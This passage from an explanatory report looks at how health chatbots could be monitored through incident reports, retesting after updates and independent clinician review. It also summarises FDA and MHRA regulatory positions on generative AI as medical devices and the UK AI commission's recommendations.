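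Incident reports can catch harm that never shows up in the chat, but only if somebody links the harm to the chat. The doctors who treated the man with bromism never had his chat log, so a useful report would include the conversation, its date and the model used, with the patient's consent. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on medical AI in February 2026. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants suggested that outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", because lay users may not notice when a product goes beyond what its maker has tested.

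An assistant needs retesting on the same cases after every update. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that products built on language models can change significantly through the model's behaviour alone. It also warns that people tend to check a system less after seeing it get things right repeatedly, so human supervision that worked at launch may weaken.

A retest can also raise false alarms. Suppose the old version failed 2 of 50 cases and the new one fails those 2 and 3 more. If updates were as likely to fix a case as to break one, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The developer should run more cases like those three before deciding, and hold back the update in the meantime if any of the three new failures could kill someone.

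Companies can do all of this because they have the conversations. Outsiders can send test messages and study chats that users donate, as the Rutgers panel did, but they can't draw a random sample of everyone's conversations. So when OpenAI reported a drop in factual problems without the underlying rate, nobody outside the company could calculate that rate. A company could let independent clinicians examine a random sample with names removed, under an agreement that lets them publish the results. Health conversations are private, so this would need safeguards, but reviews by company staff raise the same privacy problem.

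### What the US and UK regulators require

In both countries, whether software counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker intends it for. So the notice in OpenAI's terms that its services aren't for diagnosis or treatment has a regulatory use, even if it does little for patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet written rules for generative AI in medical devices. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the paper suggests stricter requirements for products that act more independently or have greater clinical significance. Makers would test a product's competence on benchmarks and then confirm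 it in clinical use, somewhat as medical schools assess trainee doctors. After release, they might have to monitor both the product and the general model it is built on.

The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, and the comment period closed on 19 October. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety because, they say, developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

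The paper is about products that are already medical devices, so it doesn't settle when a general chatbot becomes one. The FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules on some low-risk software. Mondaq reported in 2025 that experts at an FDA advisory meeting wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

*Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a post on the MHRA's MedRegs blog, sets out the agency's basic position on chatbots. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model that a developer builds, adapts or promotes for medical purposes probably is one.

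Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought that a product's actual functions and risks should matter more than its maker's stated intentions or a simple disclaimer. They also strongly recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. Their report isn't MHRA policy. Such a ban would remove good answers as well as bad ones.

They also thought "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not, because the second wording leaves the decision to the user. If the MHRA adopted that test, a company could avoid regulation by adding "may" to every diagnosis, including the wrong ones. Regulators would do better to test what users do after reading the reply.

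In its guidance on AI note-taking tools, *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, the MHRA takes a sounder approach. It ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to design out foreseeable misuse first.

The UK's rules may soon change. In September 2026 a national commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also wants more regular performance reports, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The MHRA has promised draft guidance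 by the end of December on managing changes to AI devices, and will consult next year on which AI products count as devices.

For now, UK law requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices after release, but not other products. A company that offers a general chatbot and makes no medical claims for it can therefore largely decide how closely to check the chatbot's health answers.
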